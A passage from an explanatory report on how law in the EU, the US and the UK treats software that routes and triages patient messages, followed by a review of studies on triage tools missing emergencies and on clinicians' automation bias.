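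The CJEU split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The doubtful point was whether a score can be a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court found the concept of a decision broad enough to include calculating a probability. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan if the score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

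The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA had decided nothing. The bank would have to give an explanation but couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

A company that sells urgency scores to clinics could be in the same position. Suppose nurses at a German clinic almost always leave messages with low scores until the next day. The nurses formally choose what to read first, but the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that such heavy reliance makes the score itself the decision. The judgment concerned credit, however, and the effect on the patient must be significant. Delaying a request to move a visit would not meet that test, but delaying a report of chest pain very probably would.

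A router that moves messages by itself is a simpler case in one respect, because its score takes effect without a bank employee or nurse acting on it.

The judgment does not specify how often people must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. The rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because nurses who follow 99% of the scores may be approving them without reading the messages, or the scores may be right 99% of the time.

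Article 22 does not reserve any decisions for clinicians. The Court treats it as a prohibition on solely automated decisions that applies even if the patient never invokes it, with exceptions. Such a decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. A decision that uses health data needs either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, again with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the patient may demand human intervention and contest the result. The person who intervenes doesn't need a license, and the right is of little use to patients who don't know that software has put their message aside.

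A nominal sign-off probably does not take a decision outside Article 22, since the bank's formal decision did not do so for SCHUFA's score. The United Kingdom's version of the rule, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement".

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments then dropped the change from a draft compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case reviewed the package in summer 2026, so the text the Court interpreted remained in force.

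### What the FDA counts as decision support

American device law starts from what the maker intends the software to do. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several low-risk kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for administrative support of a health care facility, so a program that only moves visits is not a device. FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* tells companies to answer its questions separately for each function, so one router can contain a scheduling function outside device law and a triage function covered by it.

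The same act excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that informs a clinician's decision without making it. The current FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated January 29, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
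2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, a lab result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendation independently, so that the professional does not mainly rely on the software.

Software that fails even one criterion doesn't qualify for this exclusion. Its maker generally has to follow device rules, which for riskier products include FDA review before sale, but the software isn't banned.

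The third criterion roughly separates informing from deciding. The FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific directive or software intended to replace the professional's judgment. Until 2026, software that offered a single recommendation failed this criterion. Under the new policy, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

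One of the FDA's examples is software that routes patients with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, either conservative treatment or a surgical specialist, and a clinician reviews the choice. The FDA would not regulate that software, but it would if the software did the same for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient might need immediate treatment. Likewise, it would not regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few ordinary measurements, but it would if the software predicted the risk over the next 24 hours.

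The FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A clinician who has to act urgently probably can't check the reasons behind a recommendation. The January revision removed time pressure from the agency's reading of the third criterion, as National Law Review notes, but kept it in the fourth. Software that detects a possible stroke from a patient's record and alerts a clinician is still a device. So is software that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major center.

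A program that analyzes the chest pain report and warns a nurse of a possible heart attack would probably be a device. The FDA's guidance is much less clear about a program that only labels the report "symptom" and puts it in a queue, even though the patient is safer with the first program.

Software that advises patients falls outside the exclusion because the third criterion requires the user to be a professional. Software that answered the dizzy patient's question about tonight's dose could not rely on the exclusion. But the FDA does not enforce device rules against some functions it considers lower-risk, and its 2022 policy on device software lists among them a symptom questionnaire that recommends the most appropriate type of health care facility. A questionnaire that sends someone with chest pain to an urgent care clinic instead of an emergency room could fit that description, even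 though where the patient goes may be the most important decision of the day.

The question about a blood test shows the boundary most clearly. The same policy distinguishes displaying a result, with general background on the test, from interpreting it. A standard page on potassium is background. But if software chooses between a page headed "slightly high and usually harmless" and one headed "call us today", it is interpreting the result, even though each page is general. The "usually harmless" page could be badly wrong for a patient who takes a drug that raises potassium.

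The FDA's rules do not reserve any decision for a licensed person. The guidance defines a health care professional as anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists and technologists. This is much broader than the American Medical Association's definition of a qualified human. The fourth criterion requires the software to make review possible, but it does not require the professional to review anything. The software does not become a device if a clinician clicks "accept" without reading.

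Software with FDA clearance can even act alone. According to Salazar, the FDA in June 2026 cleared UpDoc, which adjusts patients' insulin doses between physician visits. In the same week, Utah's medical licensing board was trying to suspend Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription renewal pilot, although its system had more physician supervision than UpDoc. Salazar presents this as a sign that regulators lack a shared vocabulary. It also reflects their different roles, since the FDA evaluates whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use, while a licensing board decides who may practice medicine.

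Because device law depends on intended use, it would probably not cover a router that a company builds and sells to sort administrative mail, even if the router sends messages describing symptoms to the billing queue. The court in SCHUFA considered what happened to people who got a low score, and the same approach would take into account the router's effects on patients.

### Denials, delays and licenses in California

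California much more directly protects decisions by health plans and insurers about whether care is medically necessary. Senate Bill 1120, which RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare* calls the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has been in force since January 1, 2025. It says software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024). Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved may make that determination.

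The law also requires the professional to review and consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances, so a nominal sign-off does not comply. A reviewer who spent about a second on a claim, as Cigna's reviewers reportedly did, could hardly have considered all three. Proving that a particular sign-off was nominal is harder, because a signature does not show how long the review took. When a plan writes to a clinician about a denial, it must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number.

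The act is looser about approvals. Plan staff who are not clinicians may approve a request, and the ban on software covers only denying, delaying and modifying. The act also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which could be read to include approvals. But that provision refers back to a clause about denials and modifications, so the more natural reading allows software to approve requests. Looser rules for approvals make sense for an insurer, since a treating clinician has already asked for the care. They would make less sense for prescriptions, because a wrongly approved drug can poison the patient.

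Because the act covers "delay", it could apply to routing. A plan normally has up to five business days to decide, but no more than 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. Software that sorts an urgent request into the standard queue can therefore add days to the wait without denying anything. Whether this breaks the law would depend on whether the software delayed the care on grounds of medical necessity or just misfiled the request.

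Senate Bill 1120 governs insurers, so it would not protect the dizzy patient from a clinic's router. It was the second law of its kind, after Colorado's, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024), and it matched federal guidance for private Medicare plans. In 2025, Texas banned automated systems from making adverse determinations in insurance reviews.

A second California law, Assembly Bill 489, took effect in January 2026. It bars AI companies from using titles, letters or phrases that falsely imply that a system holds a health care license or that a licensed person is providing its advice. If software answered the dizzy patient under the heading "Advice from your nurse" and no nurse was involved, the heading could break the law. The same advice under a plainer heading would not, because the law covers how the advice is presented and leaves who may make the decision to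 other statutes.

### Therapy laws in Illinois and elsewhere

Illinois has drawn the most detailed boundary between administrative and clinical work, but only for mental health care. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows licensed therapists to use AI for scheduling, reminders, billing and messages about logistics. With some conditions, they may also use it to keep records and find referrals. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may produce treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations only if the licensed professional reviews and approves them. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

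The Illinois law gives less detail than California's act about what counts as review. A therapist who skims a plan and approves it has arguably complied, but remains fully responsible for the software's output. The law bars software from making independent decisions or holding therapeutic conversations, even if a therapist signs off.

The ban on detecting mental states creates the hardest case for a router. The Meadows Institute's *Accelerating Optimal Care Placement at Intake* describes an arrangement that most supporters of a fixed boundary would welcome. A patient fills in a form, and software predicts how severe the problem is, recommends a level of care and flags urgent cases. A clinician then reviews the recommendation and meets the patient to settle the plan. The institute cites an American telehealth network that used AI risk assessment to cut the wait for a crisis specialist's review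 from about nine hours to 13 minutes.

In Illinois, a therapist could probably use software to draft the recommendation, since a clinician approves it. But to move a suicidal patient to the front of the queue, the software has to detect despair, which is arguably detecting a mental state. The law makes no exception for software that does this to bring in a human sooner. A clinic that took the ban literally would have to read messages in the order they arrived, or have staff read all of them immediately. A better rule would distinguish between using the software's estimate to call a clinician and using it to keep one away.

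Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, comes closest to writing the license test into law. It bars companies from offering AI specifically programmed to provide a service that would count as professional mental or behavioral health care if a person provided it. Texas is more permissive about medicine in general. Its Senate Bill 1188 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations within the scope of their licenses, provided they review the records the AI creates. Many more such laws may follow. By Salazar's count, more than forty states introduced over 240 health-related AI bills in 2026.

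### Human oversight in the EU and the UK

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software for triaging emergency patients and most AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system.

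Article 14 requires more than a signature because overseers must be able to interpret the output, which a screen showing only "approve" and no reasons would hardly allow. But it doesn't generally require a person to approve each case. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but they need not be licensed, so a trained administrator who watches a dashboard could qualify. That administrator can't override the system's handling of a message that the dashboard never shows.

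None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July, postponed it. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for those in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Emergency triage software could fall into either group, depending on whether it is also a device that needs outside certification.

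The amendment may also weaken Article 14 for medical devices. A new clause, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 where EU product law provides equal or better protection. Medical device law has strict rules on safety and performance, but it is debatable whether they provide equivalent human oversight.

In the United Kingdom, the line between sorting and deciding depends mostly on device law and again on the maker's intended purpose. A program that works out from symptoms how urgently someone needs care is generally a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while one that only books the appointment a patient chose is not. Makers have been able to sell much triage software in Class I, the lowest class, where they declare compliance themselves. In 2022 the government set out plans to move more software into higher classes, where an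 outside body checks it.

British device rules, like the FDA's, don't reserve the triage decision for a clinician. A separate National Health Service standard, DCB0129, requires the maker of a health IT system to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who takes charge of assessing the system's risks. Like the medical director in Iowa's proposed licensing law, this officer is responsible for the product. The patient with chest pain may still be triaged without anyone considering the case. The officer doesn't approve individual cases, so there is no sign-off that could be merely nominal.

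### The tests that survive

Asking whether software changes care is the least useful test, because the answer for a simple renewal can be yes or no. The inference test is better because it shows why ranking messages by urgency is clinical work, even when the software never names a disease. But it detects no inference in the billing queue, and a company can evade it by building the inference into a queue's opening hours.

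The license test works in most of the hard cases where the software does something. Renewing the drug and telling the patient to skip a dose both require a license. So does telling one patient that a high blood test result is harmless, though sending every patient the same page about the test does not. A fixed instruction that anyone with chest pain should call an ambulance does not require a license either, since an unlicensed receptionist can give it to every caller without assessing any of them. The test relies on laws that legislatures have already passed, and a statute can apply them to software, as Nevada's does.

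The license test misses omissions, because nobody needs a license to leave a message unread. A clinic therefore also has to ask whether a qualified person will see the whole message in time, which combines the tests of a second look and of undoing. The license test and this combined test catch different problems. A prescription renewal fails the license test even though a pharmacist looks at it afterwards. The billing message fails the combined test even though a clerk may lawfully handle bills.

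Software companies could reasonably object that this makes almost every routing decision a clinical one, since any message might mention a symptom. That is true of free-text messages, but not of a form that offers only a list of appointment times, because patients can't describe symptoms in it. Such a form still needs a clear notice about emergencies, since a patient with chest pain may pick the first free slot. A clinic that wants software to handle some requests without a clinician could start by limiting what patients can enter in those requests.

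"In time" is hard to apply to free text, because how long a message can safely wait depends on what it contains, and nobody knows that until someone has read it. The clinic can have a nurse read every message within an hour, which takes up most of the staff time the software was supposed to save. Or it can let the software estimate which messages can wait, but then patients' safety depends on how accurate that estimate is.

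## How often automated routers miss the cases that need a clinician

If a clinic receives 10,000 messages and 200 of them need a clinician, a router with 95% sensitivity catches 190 and misses 10. If its specificity is 90%, it also wrongly flags 980 of the other 9,800, so only 190 of the 1,170 flagged messages, about 16%, need a clinician.

Even with that low percentage, a nurse who reads only the alerts reads 1,170 messages instead of 10,000. The ten missed messages are a bigger concern because a clinician may never open them.

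Lowering the threshold would catch more of the ten, but it would also flag more harmless messages because the scores of the two groups overlap. For example, "bit of chest pain, probably nothing" can score lower than three worried paragraphs about a cold. To catch the chest pain message, the router has to flag every message that scores at least as high, and there are 49 harmless messages for every serious one. The table gives made-up figures for one router at three thresholds.

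| Threshold | Serious messages missed, of 200 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 196 | 45% |
| Middle | 10 | 980 | 16% |
| Low | 2 | 2,450 | 7% |

The best row depends on how bad each kind of error is, as in the reject rule. To reduce both errors at once, the clinic needs a better model or more information about the patient.

### How averages hide the misses

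A router that flagged nobody would classify 9,800 of the 10,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 98%, but it would miss every patient who needed a clinician.

The keyword classifier in *ClinicalBench* is a real example of the same effect, although it routes questions about hospital records instead of routing patients. It scored 68% on 400 test questions, mostly because 240 of them belonged on the default route and all 240 counted as correct. Sending every question down the default route would have scored 60%. The classifier was right about only 32 of the other 160 questions, or 20%. It recognized half of the questions about what had changed between admissions, a third of those about a patient's current state, and none of those about past conditions or family history.

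Routing errors mattered for some types of question but not others. The system answered 60% of questions about past conditions correctly with either the keyword classifier or perfect routing. For questions about changes, it answered 97% correctly with perfect routing but only 30% with the keyword classifier. A clinic would need to break down its own router's results by type of message and by what happened to the patient afterwards.

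### Portal messages and online triage

Much of the testing on portal messages uses invented ones, partly because real ones are protected health information. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* used messages written by a language model. A general model given only instructions had a macro-F1 score of 0.295 out of 1 for urgency. Macro-F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms and weights every urgency level equally. Models trained on synthetic messages did far better, but they were also tested on synthetic messages.

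*Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* reports near-perfect agreement for ChatGPT, again on simulated messages. It also describes the usual alternative to automated triage, in which clinicians answer messages in the order they arrive, as time allows. A serious message can then wait a long time. If staff still read every message, a router that misses a serious one adds harm only by moving flagged messages ahead of it. The harm can be much greater if the router sends the serious message to the billing office.

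Software can also rank messages by urgency instead of dividing them into urgent and not urgent. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) has models compare two messages at a time and choose the more urgent one. A clinic could use these comparisons to order its whole queue. Staff would then read a misjudged message late rather than never, but possibly after the patient had collapsed.

The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that under-triage (rating a case as less urgent than it is) in online triage for general practice ranged from 2% of 581 assessments to 17.2% of 877. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 29%. The 2% rate may reflect a stricter definition that counted only potentially harmful errors.

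None of the reviewed studies reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. In the study with the 17.2% rate, researchers individually examined 21 critical assessments and found that none had compromised patient safety. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if one in ten such assessments led to harm, there would be about an 11% chance of finding no harm in 21. A correct rating also doesn't guarantee that a patient gets care. In another study, 53% of the patients whom the software rated as emergencies had no emergency department visit within 48 hours.

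### CLARITY: half of the emergencies

CLARITY, a Russian system, asks patients about their symptoms, suggests possible diagnoses and refers them to a specialist. In *CLARITY*, Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues (2025) report 55,856 dialogues on a national telehealth platform. Experts annotated 2,500 dialogues to check the system's performance.

Three physicians independently labelled 682 chats to test CLARITY's emergency detector. The detector found 49% of the emergencies. About 72% of its alerts were for real emergencies, and it raised false alarms on 2% of the other chats. The clinicians involved accepted the low sensitivity to keep false alarms below 2%, because every alert goes to an on-call physician and may lead to an ambulance. Shaposhnikov and colleagues say that catching more emergencies would double the number of alerts and overwhelm the staff.

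Shaposhnikov and colleagues estimate that about 7% of dialogues are truly critical. At that rate, 10,000 dialogues would include 700 emergencies, and the detector would miss about 360. Every user also sees a questionnaire about warning signs, which may catch some of the missed cases. In use, the system marked 7.4% of cases as urgent, which they describe as in line with emergency department statistics, but a similar percentage does not show that the system marked the right cases.

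Shaposhnikov and colleagues compare CLARITY with human routing on the choice of specialist, not on emergencies. Its first choice matched the experts' 77% of the time, and the researchers conclude that it surpasses typical human performance. However, they give no accuracy figure for people routing the same patients, and the 77% comes from 360 staged chats in which doctors or actors played the patients. Their evidence that CLARITY is fast is better. Its consultations averaged 2 minutes 13 seconds, compared with the six or seven minutes they estimate for a general practitioner. They did not follow patients to check whether the faster referrals were right.

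### ChatGPT Health and the retest

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises consumers directly. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. They wrote 60 cases and tested each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends or family played down the symptoms.

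The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, all from four vignettes about two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In that case, ChatGPT Health identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is developing.

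Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic version of each case through six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic versions. The six models' under-triage rate on those four depended heavily on the format:

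| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original wording, multiple-choice answer | 17% |
| Natural wording, free-text answer | 50% |
| Natural wording, one-letter answer | 21% |

In every free-text "miss", the model advised the patient to be seen the same day, often with instructions to go to an emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scoring classified that advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who audited the scoring also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately. So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often such models would leave a patient in danger.

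Answer format matters for routers because a router has to reduce its assessment to a choice of queue. In a smaller experiment on one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 answers where it had to choose a letter. In the full retest, however, the one-letter format did better than free text. A clinic can't assume that a model's result in one format will hold in another, so it should test the exact prompt and categories it plans to use.

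*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested more recent models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 5% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9% and Grok 4.1 13%. Among high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

The choice of test cases can also inflate a model's accuracy. Six models averaged 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, where half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies. Sending every patient to the emergency department would have been 50% accurate on those vignettes and missed no emergencies, but it would be at most 2% accurate in the clinic with 10,000 messages.

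### Crisis detection in mental-health messages

A crisis detector can bring help hours sooner, but its alerts can be less reliable in use than in a test. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports a test on 178 statements, of which 104 were crises such as "I want to end it all". The detector caught 86 of the crises, missed 18 and raised two false alarms, so 98% of its alerts were real. If 200 of 10,000 messages were crises, the same error rates would produce about 35 misses and 265 false alarms, and only 38% of the alerts would be real.

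In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots messages based on 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies as less urgent than they were (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). The other 763 of their 786 wrong ratings were too urgent. They correctly rated only 20% of the patients who needed an assessment within a week, so a clinic that used them would have many unnecessary urgent referrals.

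The chatbots also rated their confidence as high for all 23 missed emergencies, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a clinician would have caught none of them. In many of these cases, the chatbot noted that the patient was deteriorating badly but still advised care within 24 to 48 hours because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent.

ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard, a banner that links to a suicide hotline. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did, nearly the reverse of what a clinician would want.

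Software that recognizes a crisis must also respond well to it. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

### How often people miss them

Clinicians also miss emergencies. In the video test by Goh and colleagues, 88% of the physicians did not choose the emergency department. This miss rate is much higher than the chatbots' in the psychiatric test, but it comes from a single case. The figure is also for physicians, while in many clinics a nurse or medical assistant sorts the messages.

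Ranji thinks that human clinicians still do better in real-world triage, where they can examine or question the patient. A telephone nurse can hear that a caller is short of breath, while a router has only one written message to read. The nurse has less of an advantage when working from written messages alone. To compare their error rates fairly, a clinic would have to give the nurse and the router the same messages and count the serious cases each one missed.

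Even then, someone would have to decide which cases were serious. In the psychiatric study, clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time, so part of any measured miss rate reflects disagreement about the right answer. But the chatbots' miss rate was no lower, at 8.1%, on cases that at least 75% of clinicians called emergencies.

### Mixed, vague and unusual messages

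Messages with several requests could account for most of a router's misses. Suppose 60 of the clinic's 200 serious messages also contain a routine request, and the router catches 88% of those 60 and 98% of the other 140. Its overall sensitivity is still 95%, but about seven of its ten misses are among the 60 messages that also contain a routine request.

Some results from ChatGPT Health suggest that harmless content can hide a danger. One vignette described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The crisis banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal test results. Reassurance from family or friends also changed the advice more often in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care. A patient's message such as "my wife says it's nothing, and can you move my Thursday visit?" contains both reassurance and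 other harmless content.

Vague wording gives software little information. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, argues that triage software can be good at finding someone at risk of a heart attack but fail a woman who says she is "just off". The retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a similar pattern. With free-text answers, there were 103 judgments of under-triage for cases that gave only symptoms and history, and 34 for cases that also included measurements. Patients writing from home can usually report only symptoms.

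Models also do worse when they have to find the problem themselves, as they must when a patient asks "is this result OK?" Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, found that ten models answered nearly every question about medical guidelines correctly but earned only 18% to 45% of the available points when they had to find the problem in a laboratory report. The scoring required them to name supporting evidence, which a router wouldn't have to do, so these figures probably overstate the difficulty of routing.

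*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* instructs models to judge urgency by medical content, not tone, and gives health anxiety as an example of something that is not medically urgent. This should reduce false alarms from worried patients and help those who describe a serious symptom calmly. But a model that attributes an anxious patient's symptoms to anxiety could miss a heart attack.

Patients who write in another language, or describe symptoms in ways that are unusual in the training data, may be at particular risk of being missed. *AI Triage in Primary Care* warns that software calibrated mainly on majority-language, younger or white patients could systematically underestimate how urgent these patients' cases are. A single clinic would struggle to test this prediction. If it had 200 serious messages and 5% were in Spanish, it would have only ten to check. A router that caught all ten could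 still miss a quarter of such messages in the long run.

The clinics with the strongest reasons to buy a router may serve patients unlike those in the tests. According to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, message backlogs are concentrated at clinics for low-income patients, which often lack the staff to sort messages.

Some patients are atypical in ways that even a careful reading of their message can't reveal. In *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) imagine a patient with paranoid schizophrenia who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" A language model gives advice that would suit most people who wrote this, such as calling the police or hiding, but it could reinforce this patient's delusion. A router could fail the same patient by labelling the message "not medical".

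The argument is philosophical and includes no error rates, but the difficulty is real because a patient would describe a threat in the same words whether or not it existed. Access to the patient's record would help if it contained the diagnosis, but not in a first episode of psychosis, when there is no diagnosis yet. Garcia, Chua and Brah don't think training or better instructions can eliminate the problem, so they propose that regulators approve such systems in stages, for particular settings, and be able to reverse that approval.

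### Catching more, and what it costs

If the clinic added a second, equally good router and flagged a message whenever either one did, the expected number of misses would fall from ten to less than one, provided their errors were independent. False alarms would nearly double, from 980 to about 1,860.

CLARITY's developers plan to lower the first threshold to catch more emergencies, then check each alert in a second stage. That stage would ask a language model about the alert three times and keep the alert if at least two answers confirmed it. This should remove some false alarms, but it can also discard a real emergency, and three runs of the same model are likely to repeat the same mistake.

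Asking the patient a question adds information, so it can reduce both misses and false alarms. In the retest of the ChatGPT Health cases, 37% of the models' free-text answers included at least one question for the patient, and 60% made the advice depend on information the model didn't have. The test ended before the patient could reply. In a clinic, questions would cause delay, and a patient who stopped answering would need a nurse's attention by default.

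Training and better instructions can also improve a router without simply moving its threshold. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed to be seen. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%. These were the highest results in the study, but each came from a single run.

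A clinic also has to find out how many serious cases it is missing, and it can't learn this from the alerts. In the example, the router leaves 8,830 messages unflagged, and ten of them are serious. A nurse who read 500 of these at random would most likely find none of the ten. The nurse would have to read about 2,300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, roughly twice as many messages as the router flagged.

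## Whether a reviewing clinician catches the machine's errors

A nurse who opens a misrouted message also sees the router's label, perhaps "medication question, not urgent", and may agree with it. Every human-in-the-loop plan relies on the nurse to notice when the label is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they reject it. Rejection rates ranged from about one in five to more than four in five.

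### A problem first studied in cockpits

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned pilots, who sometimes missed a fault because the automated system had not reported it, or followed a wrong instruction that their other instruments contradicted. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this work together with research on complacency, the failure to monitor a machine while other tasks compete for attention. They concluded that attention plays a central part in both problems, which affected experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

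Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of automation bias in 2012. According to the research summary in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), inexperience, overconfidence, mental workload, trust in the system and screen design may all affect this bias, but later studies have not settled whether any of them does so consistently.

Wrong advice can also mislead clinicians when they think it came from a person. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Physicians were less accurate when the advice was wrong, whatever its supposed source, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). A nurse might therefore defer to a colleague's "not urgent" label as readily as to a router's.

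### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing and categorizing breast images. The researchers had chosen the "AI" suggestions themselves. The first ten were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

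| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were much more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the mammogram was.

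The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the benefit of right ones. The radiologists never rated the same mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. For example, if the inexperienced group would have been right half of the time unaided, the right suggestions raised its accuracy by about 30 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 30.

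*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The very experienced readers' rate was 63.3% both times. This suggests that expertise can fully protect against automation bias on some tasks, although each group had only 30 such readings.

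These are errors of commission. A missed emergency in a router's unflagged pile is more likely to lead to an error of omission, and one small study suggests these can be just as serious. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the result doesn't give a rate for ordinary screening, but it suggests that readers treated the lack of a mark as evidence that nothing was there.

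### Physicians and language models

Language models give advice in fluent sentences with reasons, which may make errors harder to spot. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

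About 70% of each group chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians whose AI gave flawed recommendations in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors didn't lower scores on the other three, the drop on the flawed cases would be about 28 points.

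Many products now cite sources so that clinicians can check the answers. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built such a system, CORA, and tested it with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their original choice.

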